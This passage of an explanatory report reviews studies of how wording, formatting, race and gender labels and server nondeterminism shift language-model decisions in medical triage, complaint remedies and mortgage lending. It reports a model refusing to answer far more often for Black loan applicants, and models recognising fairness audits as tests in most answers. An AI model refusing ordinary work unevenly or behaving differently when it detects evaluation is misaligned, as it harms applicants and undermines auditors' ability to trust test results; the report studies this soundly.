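Claude Haiku 4.5 also stated less often that the diagnosis was uncertain, doing so in 68.3% of its answers to patients' own words but only 22.8% of its answers to neutral summaries. A clinic might well tidy up patients' messages before giving them to a model, and these results suggest that doing so could remove some warnings about uncertainty.

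However, the rewriting also changed the question. Many patients had asked for several things, such as a diagnosis, a treatment and reassurance. Every neutral summary ended by asking for the most likely diagnosis, and a shorter list is a reasonable answer to that. The changed question probably doesn't explain the whole effect, since neutralizing only the tone moved the results in broadly the same direction.

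A longer list of diagnoses doesn't always mean better care. The doctors who had originally answered these patients named 2.18 conditions on average and only 16.7% of the safety-critical ones, though they were writing replies, not trying to list every possibility. Two clinicians reviewed 50 of the reference lists and agreed that 20% lacked at least one safety-critical diagnosis, so the comparison between the two versions is more informative than the percentages themselves.

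These results make it hard to give patients simple advice about how to write. Dramatic language led to less care in the earlier study, but in this one a calmer message led to fewer warnings. The studies used different models and measured different things, so they don't contradict each other, but neither supports the general claim that models give safer advice when patients write calmly.

### When is a detail irrelevant?

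Patients' records also contain details that seem irrelevant to the decision. In *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026) tested how such details affect a score for the risk that a psychiatric patient will need hospital care. They created 50 synthetic patients with 15 clinically relevant features each, then added up to 50 supposedly insignificant details in batches of five. They ran the test on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o mini. Each model scored every profile five times under each of four styles of instructions (neutral, logical, focused on human impact, or written as if to a clinical expert), for a total of 44,000 runs.

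The main measure was how far a patient's average score moved from its starting value. If r(*t*) is the average of five runs after *t* batches of added details, the instability is

Δ(t) = |r(t) − r(0)|.

The vertical bars remove the sign, so the measure doesn't show whether patients' risk scores went up or down. They also make random variation look like instability, because two averages of the same profile would rarely match exactly. Δ(0) is zero by definition, so the full effect of this random variation appears with the first batch of details. Panda and colleagues found that the first five details caused the largest jump in every model. They concluded that models are most sensitive to the first irrelevant information, but at least some of that jump is probably due to chance.

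A better test is whether instability kept growing as more details arrived. This growth passed the researchers' strict significance threshold for GPT-4o mini under all four styles of instructions, for Llama under three, for Claude only under the neutral instructions, and for Gemini under none. That makes 8 of 16 combinations, although the abstract reports a significant increase "across all models and prompts". The paper also gives no cutoff at which a patient would be admitted, so it isn't clear how many of these shifts would change a decision.

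The list of insignificant details is open to question too. Eye colour and a liking for chocolate are irrelevant to admission, but the list also includes exercise, relationship status, religion and skipping breakfast. A psychiatrist could reasonably want to know whether a depressed patient has stopped exercising or has a partner at home, so it may be appropriate for a model's score to change with these facts. Showing both versions of a profile to several psychiatrists would help to separate details that matter from those that don't.

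Some of the models' stated reasons were still strange. In one answer, the model added 0.5 to the risk for a driving licence, supposedly as a potential barrier to getting care or staying independent. In others, donating blood and liking vegetables each lowered the risk by 0.2. The size and even the direction of such effects varied between patients, which is hard to explain as clinical judgement. However, these are only the weights the models reported.

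### Do models respond to details that do matter?

Consistency alone is not enough, so testers also need a positive control, a change to the facts that should change the decision. *DeVisE* (Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues, 2025) created 166,731 altered notes by changing one vital sign or demographic label at a time in 1,001 notes on intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. For example, a heart rate might rise from 89 to 120 beats per minute while the rest of the note stayed the same. Eight models then predicted whether the patient would die in hospital and how long they would stay in intensive care.

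With the full notes, the predicted risk of death moved in the expected direction for 67.1% of the changes to vital signs, averaged over the models. When the researchers cut each note down to demographics and vital signs, this rose to 87.9%. The share of changes that flipped the prediction between death and survival also rose, from 4.4% to 21.9%. Some of this difference is reasonable, because a single heart rate should matter less when a doctor has a whole note to read. But a model that responds well to vital signs in a short test may respond much less to them in a realistic record.

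How often a model changes its prediction does not by itself show whether its judgement is good. On full notes, the medical model Meditron3-Phi4-14B flipped its mortality prediction for only 0.6% of changes to vital signs. That rate would look excellent in a test of irrelevant wording, but vital signs are relevant to mortality. When predicting length of stay, GPT-4.1-mini flipped more often than any other model (11.3%), but it moved in the expected direction only 56.2% of the time, not much better than chance.

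There are two reasons to be cautious about these results. First, the researchers' assumptions about which readings were worse were sometimes doubtful. They counted a systolic blood pressure of 120–139 as worse than one of 90–119, but few intensive-care doctors would think a patient at 125 was in more danger than one at 95. Second, the models weren't good at the tasks. With full notes, their accuracy on length of stay averaged 29%, compared with 25% for guessing among the four equally common answers. Their accuracy on predicting death or survival averaged 62%, but predicting survival for everyone would have been right 93% of the time, because only 7% of the patients died.

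### Tests of triage tools

Most of these experiments use models directly, without the instructions and safeguards that a finished product adds. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health tool through its website in January 2026. They wrote 30 scenarios, each with and without objective data such as laboratory results and vital signs. They also varied the patient's race and gender, whether the patient mentioned a barrier to getting care, and whether the message contained a remark that could bias the judgement (an anchoring statement). The tool gave 960 answers on a four-step scale from staying at home to going to the emergency department.

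Anchoring statements raised the share of shifted answers in borderline cases from 3.3% to 13.3%, the only statistically significant result among eight planned comparisons. Whether these shifts were harmful is less clear, because physicians had accepted either of two neighbouring urgency levels for these cases, and 96% of all borderline answers were within the accepted range. In the clear and urgent cases, the tool underestimated urgency slightly less often with an anchoring statement (13.4%) than without one (17.9%), but this difference could easily be due to chance.

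The study is best known for finding that the tool underestimated 51.6% of emergencies. That figure comes from only two scenarios, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood), and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In four other scenarios with unmistakable emergencies, including stroke and bacterial meningitis, the tool did not underestimate the emergency in any of its 128 answers. The result is good reason to worry about the tool's asthma advice, but it doesn't reliably estimate how often the tool misses emergencies in general.

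The ketoacidosis case is more relevant to drift. Without laboratory results, the tool sent the patient to the emergency department in all 16 versions. When the results were included, it advised seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours in 5 of 16. The results met the criteria for ketoacidosis, so they should have made the emergency more obvious, but the tool's explanations described the normal potassium and creatinine levels as reassuring. The advice varied even though all 16 versions with results contained the same clinical facts. Each version ran only once, so some of the variation may be chance.

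Adding laboratory values and vital signs also changed how often ChatGPT Health displayed its crisis notice for users who may be in danger. In one scenario, the patient had suicidal thoughts and had identified a method. The notice appeared in all 16 versions without the data and in none of the 16 with it. In another scenario, about a patient whose antidepressants had failed, adding the data raised the count from 7 to 16. Across all seven suicide scenarios, the notice appeared 18 times with the data and 23 times without it, so the totals don't show these opposite effects. Blood tests can't show that a person with a suicide plan is safe. The missing notices are among the shifts in these studies that are hardest to defend and most likely to cause serious harm.

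Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, gave the same 960 prompts to OpenEvidence, a tool for physicians that looks up medical literature before it answers. Anchoring statements had no detectable effect on its answers. It underestimated the urgency of 12.5% of the emergencies, all in versions without objective data. It also declined to assign a level of urgency to 65 prompts, all describing mild cases by symptoms alone. Sensitivity to anchoring statements therefore depends on the product, and results for one triage tool don't carry over to another.

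Both tools erred far more often by recommending too much care. ChatGPT Health did so for 64.8% of the patients who could have stayed at home, and OpenEvidence for 68.0%. Such an error is much less dangerous than a missed emergency, but it can still cost a patient money and cause worry, and many unnecessary visits would fill waiting rooms that sicker people need. Patients may also stop listening to a tool that nearly always sends them to a doctor.

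### Gender and race

The evidence is mixed on whether a label such as "woman" or "Black" changes the advice, which is a question about fairness as well as drift. Gourabathina and colleagues found that their changes often affected women more than men. When the researchers added whitespace, for example, the models made about 7% more errors for women. The models were also more likely to wrongly tell women to manage at home. Similar gaps appeared when the researchers removed the gender markers, asked each model to guess the patient's gender and grouped the patients by those guesses.

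The men and women in that comparison were different people with different complaints, which could explain some of the gap. Swapping the gender in the same message is a fairer test. The swap moved advice towards home care by 5.15 points, almost the same as changing the message to lower case (5.16 points). The models may therefore be reacting to almost any edit, not to gender in particular. But the researchers swapped gender in both directions, so the average could also hide a harm to women and a benefit to men.

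In the intensive-care notes, changing the gender or race label flipped up to 23% of predictions, although the average effects were small. Where the differences were significant, most models predicted longer stays for Black patients and shorter stays for women and for White, Asian and Pacific patients. Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues note that this pattern matches known disparities in health care. Such forecasts might be accurate and still be a bad basis for deciding who gets a bed.

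Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant effect of race or gender on ChatGPT Health's recommendations, but their test could have missed a large one. In clear and urgent cases, the tool underestimated the urgency 19 times for Black patients and 16 times for White patients, out of 112 each. The data are compatible with Black patients having anywhere from half to more than seven times the odds of such an error that White patients have. Four of the five errors on the ketoacidosis case with laboratory results were in versions about Black patients, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 28% of the time.

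A change in advice after swapping the patient's gender is weaker evidence of a fault than a change after converting the text to lower case, because a patient's sex can properly affect the advice. Gourabathina and colleagues excluded cancers such as ovarian and prostate cancer, but many diseases that affect both sexes are more common in one, and doctors rightly take that into account.

### What vignettes cannot show

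Nearly all of this evidence comes from old records or vignettes, which are short written cases. Researchers can change one detail in either and hold everything else fixed, which is impossible with a real patient. But a changed recommendation harms someone only if the person acts on it, nobody corrects it and the illness gets worse in the meantime. Vignettes also don't show how common each situation is, so a tool's overall error rate in a test depends on the mix of cases the researchers wrote, such as how many were asthma attacks and how many were sore throats.

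People also leave out information when they describe an illness. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026), several of whose authors work for the company Atman Labs, summarises a randomized study of 1,298 members of the public by Bean, Payne and colleagues. GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ identified the relevant condition in 94.9% of scenarios when they received the written case. When people described the problem in conversation, the figure fell below 34.5%, and the participants did no better than a control group without AI. These models are now old, but the size of the drop suggests that missing information could matter far more than typos or tone. Most vignette studies also prevent models from asking for the missing information. Ramaswamy and colleagues, for example, instructed ChatGPT Health to choose a level of urgency even if it would normally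 have asked a question first.

Studies with real patients are rare. Sivanathan and colleagues cite one review in which only 5% of 519 evaluations used real patient data, and another that found nineteen prospective randomized trials with real-world data among 4,609 studies. They also describe a study of decision support in sixteen Kenyan clinics, where the software gave harmful advice in 7.8% of encounters. Clinicians followed at least part of that advice 59% of the time, but the follow-up found no patient who was worse off as a result. Wrong advice evidently doesn't always injure patients, though a study would need to be very large to detect rare but serious harm.

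## Does the way an application or complaint is written change financial decisions?

Rewriting a complaint about a bank can change whether a language model awards the customer money, even when the rewrite is meant to keep every fact. In one large test, two versions of the same complaint received different decisions about money in 2.6 to 6.3% of comparisons, although average gaps between social groups stayed below half a percentage point. Less is known about how the wording of loan applications affects decisions. Most tests of language models as underwriters change the applicant's race instead, and their results range from no measurable gap to a surcharge of tens of thousands of dollars over the life of a mortgage.

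### One complaint in 36 styles

In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) used real complaints from the public database of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US agency that collects complaints about banks and lenders. Two models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, separately rewrote each complaint in 36 styles, one for each combination of two ages, three settings (urban, suburban and rural), two education levels and three socioeconomic levels. The models were told to imitate how such a person would write without changing any amount, date, allegation or request.

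Three systems then chose between no action, a correction without payment, and money for each complaint. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini each judged their own rewrites and returned a single choice. The third system, TypeSafe's Jev, judged both sets and returned a probability for each remedy. Priest counted Jev as awarding money if the probability it gave to money passed a threshold, and set the threshold so that Jev awarded money as often as the GPT model whose rewrites it was judging.

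Priest first explored 2,000 complaints, then recorded the main hypotheses and the planned analysis before any of another 1,000 complaints had been rewritten. This practice, called pre-registration, stops a researcher from choosing whichever test gives the most striking result. It covers the findings about which styles did better, but not the sizes of the money gaps or the disagreement rates, which Priest calculated afterwards on the same 1,000 complaints.

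### Small gaps between groups, larger ones between versions

Complaints written in an older, college-educated or higher-status style received slightly more generous remedies. Nine of the 12 pre-registered comparisons supported this pattern. Remedies did not detectably differ between urban, suburban and rural styles. On the 1,000 new complaints, the largest gap in money awards was 0.47 percentage points, between college and high-school styles in GPT-4o-mini's decisions. In relative terms, complaints in the high-school styles received money about 5% less often. When Priest added the 2,000 earlier complaints, the largest gap was 0.84 points, between high-status and low-status styles.

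Individual decisions were less steady than these averages suggest.

| System and rewrites | Versions that won money | Two versions differed on money | Winning version, but another version loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, own rewrites | 8.6% | 3.8% | 22% |
| GPT-5-mini, own rewrites | 11.4% | 6.3% | 28% |
| Jev, GPT-4o-mini's rewrites | 8.6% | 3.3% | 19% |
| Jev, GPT-5-mini's rewrites | 11.4% | 2.6% | 11% |

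A disagreement rate of 3.8% is higher than it sounds because the systems rarely awarded money. Their instructions stated that banks had historically paid in only 2.6% of cases, and even GPT-4o-mini, which awarded money much more often, did so in only 8.6%. Most complaints had little chance of winning money in any version, so they were unlikely to produce a disagreement.

The last column, calculated from the other two, allows for this. When one version of a complaint won money from GPT-4o-mini, another version of the same complaint, picked at random, would fail to win money about 22% of the time (half of 3.8%, divided by 8.6%). For a customer who won, the chance that different phrasing would have lost the award is therefore closer to one in five than one in 25. Still, the awards were far from random. If GPT-4o-mini had paid 8.6% of versions at random, two versions would have differed 15.7%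 of the time rather than 3.8%.

Across all 36 styles, GPT-4o-mini gave mixed decisions about money on 14.6% of complaints and GPT-5-mini on 22.9%. GPT-5-mini's higher rate doesn't seem to be due to its rewrites, because Jev was more consistent on those than on GPT-4o-mini's rewrites.

Some of the disagreement is due to chance. When Priest resubmitted identical texts to GPT-4o-mini, 2.8% of its choices among the three remedies changed, though some of those changes may not have involved money.

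Social style explains little of the rest. Priest estimated how much each source contributed to the variation in Jev's probability of awarding money across versions of the same complaint. Style effects that appeared with both rewriting models accounted for 1.6%. The choice of rewriting model accounted for 47%, and another 39% came mostly from the particular phrasing. Nearly all the remainder came from the order of the answer options and from chance. The disagreement rates in the table compare versions by the same rewriting model, so they leave out the largest source of variation. Two people who described the same dispute in their own words might get different decisions more often than the table shows.

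### How an equal average can hide unequal treatment

Suppose a model decides 1,000 complaints twice, once in a formal version and once in a plain one. It awards money to 66 complaints in both versions, to 20 only in the formal version and to 20 only in the plain version. The model makes 86 awards in each style, so the average award rate is the same, but for 40 customers the award depends on which version they submit.

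Write *b* for the share of cases that succeed only in the first version and *c* for the share that succeed only in the second. Then

group gap = b − c

flip rate = b + c.

In the example, the gap is 2% − 2% = 0 and the flip rate is 2% + 2% = 4%. If all 40 of those customers had won only with the formal version, the flip rate would still be 4%, but the gap would be 4 percentage points. The flip rate is always at least as large as the gap, but it can be high even when the gap is zero.

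In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, a preliminary draft, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Google's Gemma 3 12B 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications. Both applications in a pair had the same finances, but one had a name typical of Black Americans and the other a name typical of white Americans. The model approved 407 applications with Black names and 409 with white names, but 22 pairs received different decisions, 12 in favour of the white name and 10 in favour of the Black name. Chance is unlikely to explain these differences, because the researchers always took the answer the model scored higher instead of sampling at random.

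Priest calls the group pattern profiling and the individual variation arbitrariness. They are different wrongs, and a small amount of one doesn't excuse the other. Profiling affects the same people repeatedly, since someone whose writing reveals their schooling could be disadvantaged at every bank that uses the model. When decisions are arbitrary, one customer's gain doesn't compensate another who loses money because of a turn of phrase. Arbitrary decisions need not favour any group, so an audit that compares groups may never reveal them.

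The distinction also affects what a bank should do. In Priest's test, for example, rewriting all complaints in one style narrowed some group gaps but did not make individual decisions detectably more stable.

### Did the rewrites keep the facts?

Priest also included positive controls to check that the systems responded to relevant facts. For each of 200 complaints, GPT-4o-mini wrote one version in which the bank had made a documented error with a specific loss, and another in which the customer was at fault or had agreed to the terms. GPT-4o-mini awarded money 91.5 percentage points more often in response to the first version than the second.

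Priest numbered the three remedies 0, 1 and 2 to compare the effects of facts and style. GPT-4o-mini's average remedy rose by 1.58 steps between the weak and strong versions, but differed by at most about 0.03 steps between social styles. The effect of the facts was about 49 times as large as the effect of style. This ratio was 75 for Jev and 387 for GPT-5-mini.

These ratios show that the systems read the complaints, but the ratios understate the effect of wording on an individual because the edits were drastic and the style gaps are averages in which opposite changes cancel out. GPT-5-mini had by far the best ratio, but it also changed its decisions about money most often.

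A bigger threat to the result is that some rewrites may have changed the facts. Priest had two other models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.2, compare the rewrites with the originals. Claude Opus 5.5 found a change that could reasonably alter the remedy in 3.3% of rewrites, and GPT-5.2 found one in 11.7%. Both models caught at least 98% of the deliberate edits, so they could recognise obvious changes, but only 1.8% of rewrites were flagged by both.

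If the higher figure is right and 11.7% of rewrites contain a changed fact, roughly a fifth of pairs include at least one such rewrite, which could in principle account for every disagreement. Priest tested this on 40 complaints by discarding rewrites that either auditor had flagged or in which a dollar amount had changed. GPT-4o-mini's disagreement rate fell only from 5.0% to 4.7%, and Jev's from 3.3% to 3.0%. So changed facts are probably not the main cause of the disagreements, although the sample is small and the results for Jev are consistent with a much larger fall.

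GPT-4o-mini's education and status gaps were associated mainly with vocabulary, grammar, formality and politeness, and less with how well the writer organised the account. Differences in the content of the complaint contributed little, which is some evidence that the gaps came from writing style. However, a language model generated the styles to imitate groups such as poor or elderly people, and real people's letters may differ less, or in other ways.

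### From complaints to loan applications

A complaint handler judges whether a bank made a mistake, often from the customer's own account, while a lender predicts whether someone will repay, mostly from figures such as income and credit score. Writing style has less room to affect a decision when the main evidence is numerical, so Priest's rates are not estimates for lending. The layout of the numbers can affect decisions, as the tests of table serialization showed, but that is a separate problem.

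Some lenders also ask applicants to explain what the loan is for, and the wording of that explanation can affect the decision. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) includes two versions of a request for $73,937 for a holiday. The model rejected the casual version on the grounds that a holiday was a "significant red flag", but approved the formal version on the grounds that the applicant's financial strength outweighed the concern. The two versions weren't quite equivalent, because the formal one mentioned the applicant's family and a need to rest, while the casual one mentioned having "some great times". A loan officer might also react to that difference.

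Gemma 3 12B's decisions on another pair of applications in *Biases in the Blind Spot* are harder to defend. The applicant had an income of $55,816 and a credit score of 584, and asked for $3,064 to cover legal expenses. The model made opposite decisions on the version in flawless English and the version full of errors, although it mentioned the low credit score both times. On average, it favored flawless English by a small margin of 0.035, which appears to mean a difference of 3.5 percentage points in approvals. This would mainly hurt people who are still learning English, and spelling is a poor reason for a lender to give if it has to explain a refusal.

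### When only the applicant's race differs

Researchers have tested race more thoroughly than writing style. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 real US mortgage applications from 2022 and made six versions of each, labelling the applicant Black or white and assigning a credit score of 640, 715 or 790. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then recommended approval or refusal and chose an interest rate.

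GPT-4 Turbo approved Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than otherwise identical white applicants and recommended interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. At a credit score of 654, the gaps grew to about 13.3 points in approvals and 0.47 points in interest. On an average loan of $334,000, a Black borrower with that score would pay around $35,700 more over 30 years. Changing the applicant's race must have reversed at least 8.5% of the approval decisions, because the share of reversed decisions can't be smaller than the gap in approval rates.

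The surcharge doesn't seem to reflect differences in risk. In a separate set of real loans, Black and white borrowers fell behind on payments about equally often. When Bowen and colleagues withheld race from the model, its interest rates showed no racial gap after they accounted for credit risk. The gap returned when they disclosed the borrowers' actual race.

All eight models in the study, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants. The models differed more on approvals. Meta's smaller Llama 3 model approved everyone, and neither the larger one nor an older GPT-4 showed a clear approval gap. When Claude 3 Opus answered, it approved Black applicants 9.8 percentage points less often, but it gave a usable answer for only 74% of them, compared with nearly 100% of white applicants. Refusals to answer could delay Black applicants' loans if they happen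 mainly to those applicants, even though refusing may look like a safeguard.

Lenders would seldom tell a model an applicant's race, so Bowen and colleagues also tested indirect signals. Giving an applicant a typically Black name reduced approvals by 1.3 points and raised interest rates by 0.10 points. Placing the applicant in the city with the highest share of Black residents in a state, instead of the lowest, raised rates by 0.06 points and had no clear effect on approvals. A name or city may also indicate wealth, although every version of an application had the same income, debts and credit score.

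Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, counted how many applicants were affected by race and measured the average gap. They tested five open models from mid-2024, run without randomness, on 197 invented applicants modelled on real US mortgage data. One version of the application stated the applicant's race. Another named only a university, either Howard, which is historically Black, or Brigham Young, where almost no students are Black.

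| Model | Race stated: average extra interest (points) | Race stated: applicants whose rate changed | University only: average extra interest (points) | University only: applicants whose rate changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.05 | 22% | 0.04 | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.32 | 17% | 0.16 | 14% |
| Mistral v0.3 | 0.14 | 23% | 0.01 | 11% |
| Command R | 0.23 | 35% | 0.12 | 51% |
| Command R+ | 0.16 | 42% | 0.12 | 26% |

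The average gap is a poor measure of how many people are affected. When the application named a university but did not state race, Mistral's average gap nearly disappeared, but it still offered a different rate to one applicant in nine. Command R's average gap halved, while the share of affected applicants rose from 35% to 51%. When the application stated race, the larger Llama model changed the fewest rates but had the biggest average gap, so its changes must have been large. If its average gap of 0.32 points covers all 197 applicants, those whose rate changed were offered rates about 1.85 points higher on average.

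Cook and Kazinnik cite research in which minority borrowers in the United States paid about 0.07 to 0.08 points more than others with similar finances. Four of the five models showed a larger gap than this when the application stated race. The university results call for more caution because nearly all Brigham Young students belong to one church, so the university also signals religion, and because a lender might think that degrees from the two universities lead to different earnings.

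Both teams say that lenders don't normally let a general-purpose model decide on mortgages by itself.

### Can instructions remove the bias?

Bowen and colleagues repeated the GPT-4 Turbo test with "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each question. The approval gap disappeared, and the interest gap fell from 0.35 to 0.14 points. An instruction to comply with fair-lending law closed only about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the interest gap.

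The instruction is only one sentence long, but it also lowered the average interest rate for white applicants by about 0.11 points, even though their applications hadn't changed. A bank that added it to make lending fairer would therefore also change the rates it charges. And an approval gap of zero, as in the example of the 1,000 complaints, doesn't show that race has stopped affecting individual decisions.

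Cook and Kazinnik found that information about race persisted inside the models as they worked, and they worry that an instruction might hide the bias without removing it. Another of their tests gives this worry some support by showing how easily instructions can change the gap. When an application gave only a credit score and race, Mistral charged Black applicants 0.31 points more when told it was a white loan officer and 0.37 points less when told it was a Black one. With fuller applications, Black applicants paid more in both cases, by 0.14 and 0.07 points, so the loan officer's stated race had less effect when the model had more financial detail.

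### Are newer models fairer?

Newer audits have found much smaller gaps, but they use weaker signals of race. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on hiring, lending and medical triage. The applications differed only in the applicant's name. The models rated each application from 1 to 5, approved or refused it, and ranked it against three others. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for the number of tests.

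That is good evidence against large effects of names on these models' decisions. It doesn't show that the problems of 2024 have gone away, because Bowen and colleagues also found much smaller gaps with names than with stated race. The new test also left out interest rates, which showed the most consistent gap in the older models. For lending, it used only 12 basic credit files and could not have detected a ranking penalty smaller than 0.132 places, about twice the largest penalty reported in earlier research on charitable aid.

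Vohra and Ravikiran also found that the models could often detect when they were being tested. Given four applications that were identical except for names associated with different races, the models ranked all four equally every time. Asked later what such a request was for, they called it a test of fairness or bias in about 89% of answers. The researchers therefore also mixed in applications of different quality, and the models then volunteered that explanation only 2% of the time. The gaps between groups were still not significant. In these mixed rankings, being listed first improved an applicant's position by 0.11 places, an effect at least comparable to that of any racial or gender signal. The order of applicants is therefore also a concern for lenders that compare several in one request.

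The mortgage test with Gemma 3 12B supports the same conclusion. The gap was two approvals in 1,500, so a true gap of 1.3 points, the effect of names on GPT-4 Turbo, is unlikely. Tripathy and Buckmann also found no overall racial gap in Qwen2.5 14B or Llama 3.1 8B. But Llama 3.1 8B gave Black applicants higher interest rates in Cook and Kazinnik's test. The two studies signalled race differently, and one asked for an approval while the other asked for an interest rate. Either difference could explain why only one found a gap.

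Names can still cause errors in other parts of the work. *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that firms have recently begun to use language-model agents alongside human mortgage officers. It tested models on questions that arise while a lender processes an application, and the best commercial model reached an F1 score of only 80.8%. The models also made systematic errors, linked to non-English names, about whether applicants were foreign. An audit of final approvals could miss such an error, just as it could miss a misread payslip.

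## How much of the change is chance, and why do studies disagree about its size?

Chance accounts for almost none of the changed answers in some tests and for most of them in others. Studies of wording report effects ranging from almost none to a change in a third of recommendations. These studies conflict less than their results suggest, because they gave the models different kinds of decisions and counted changes differently.

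### Why identical requests produce different answers

At temperature zero, the software always picks the word to which the model gives the highest probability. Identical requests should then produce identical answers, but often they don't. *LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) cites a test at temperature zero in which a 235-billion-parameter model produced 80 different texts from 1,000 identical requests. Thinking Machines Lab, the AI company that ran the test, explains the cause in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

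Computers round these numbers to a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, does the same with the second 4, and ends with 1,000. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and then rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

The order of the additions changes because of other people's requests. A server processes several requests together in a batch, and its software splits up long sums differently for large and small batches to keep the chip busy. The same request can therefore get slightly different arithmetic at quiet and busy times, and the sender can't see how busy the server is. The chip does many calculations at once, but their unpredictable finishing times don't explain the variation. Thinking Machines Lab points out that such a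 chip returns exactly the same result each time it repeats the same matrix multiplication.

A rounding difference usually has no visible effect. But if two words are almost equally probable, it can change which one the software picks, and because each word depends on the ones before it, the rest of the answer may change too. When the two words are "yes" and "no", a different pick reverses the decision.

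A random seed makes the random choice of words repeatable, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic, so answers can still vary. According to *Vosti* (2026), a paper on repeatable servers, variation can also arise when the server processes a long prompt in pieces or reuses stored results from an earlier request, so correcting the arithmetic alone isn't enough. Bugs can have similar effects. Khatchadourian and Franco mention one that Anthropic reported in September 2025, which caused odd answers from Claude only at certain batch sizes.

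Many systems in banks and hospitals also search a collection of documents and add the best passages to the request. If two passages tie in the search, their order can change between runs, which changes the text the model receives. Khatchadourian and Franco attribute some of the variation in their earlier runs to the order of retrieved passages, and their software now sorts passages by fixed rules. However, they report in an appendix to the same paper that changing the order had no effect at temperature zero, so it isn't clear how much the sorting helped.

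### Can servers give repeatable answers?

Engineers can remove most of this variation by making the order of additions independent of the batch. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab's method produced identical outputs in 1,000 runs with an overhead of about 61.5%, which the developers of the server program SGLang later cut to about 34%. In LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), SGLang's normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs per 50-trial test, while its deterministic mode always produced one.

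*LLM-42* (2026) describes a single request that required repeatability, which slowed down the whole batch and cut the server's output by 56%. The paper suggests that such slowdowns may be why companies have mostly used repeatable modes for debugging and verification. It proposes applying repeatability checks only to the requests that need them, so a bank could make its credit decisions repeatable without slowing down its other work.

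Newer methods are faster. *CoRun* (2026) reports 15–324% more output than servers whose arithmetic is fully independent of the batch. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports taking 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per word as a normal server, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for existing deterministic modes. These are the developers' own measurements, but if other teams confirm them, slower output will no longer be a good reason to accept random variation in important decisions.

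A repeatable server would help an auditor who reruns a disputed decision, but it wouldn't make the Markdown and JSON versions of a record agree. In the table-format test, GPT-6 Luna Decisions was perfectly repeatable, but its decisions still changed with the format. Repeatability can also make a near-tie look like a firm judgement. If a model is almost evenly split between approving and refusing a loan, a repeatable server will return the same answer every time, so the bank may never learn how close the decision was.

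### What did IBM's study measure?

Khatchadourian and Franco, who work at IBM, tested how often five models gave the same output when rerun on three financial tasks. The models answered questions about the annual reports of three US banks, wrote short client summaries, and turned questions into database queries. Each combination of model, task and temperature (0 or 0.2) was run 16 times, for a total of 480 runs. The table shows the share of identical outputs at temperature 0.

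| Model | Questions about annual reports | Database queries | Client summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite-3-8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral-Medium-2505 | 56.3% | 100% | 87.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The researchers concluded that banks should use models with 7 or 8 billion parameters for regulated work and avoid using the largest ones for it. The results don't support such a strong conclusion.

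The study compared texts rather than decisions. It counted two outputs as identical only if every character matched, so two answers that gave the same figure in different words counted as drift. Khatchadourian and Franco list decision flips among their measures but report no flip rates. The 12.5% match rate for GPT-OSS-120B therefore doesn't mean that seven out of eight decisions changed, and perhaps none did. The study did check facts for Qwen2.5-7B at a temperature of 0.2, where only 56% of its answers about annual reports were identical. The share of answers with a different figure or citation ranged from 0 to 37.5%, so some of the changes affected more than the wording.

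The claim about size also rests on only five models, which differ in much more than size. They come from different developers, and Qwen2.5-7B ran on a local machine while the other four ran on IBM's cloud service. Llama-3.3-70B repeated its outputs more often than Mistral-Medium, which the paper lists as smaller. When the researchers made GPT-OSS-120B's choice of words more random, its share of identical database queries rose from 12.5% to 31.3%. One would expect the share to fall, so the rise shows how much results from 16 runs can vary by chance. Even 16 identical outputs out of 16 are compatible with a true rate as low as 80.6%.

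Khatchadourian and Franco suggest that large models vary because of their architecture. The work on servers points to a different cause, arithmetic that changes with the batch, and Xin and colleagues removed this dependence in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. A bank that chose a small model for its consistency might therefore give up accuracy to solve a problem that its vendor could fix on the server. Khatchadourian and Franco acknowledge that they measured repeatability, not correctness.

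### The same odds as a gain or a loss

*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the one that tested file formats) separates chance from wording most clearly. The team wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, education and careers, and legal disputes. In one, a person is considering investing $8,000 of their $20,000 savings in a friend's startup. The gain version gives a 60% chance that the investment will lead to a positive financial outcome, and the loss version gives a 40% chance that it will not. Each scenario appeared with four probabilities of success, from 20% to 80%, and seven models answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain" at temperature zero.

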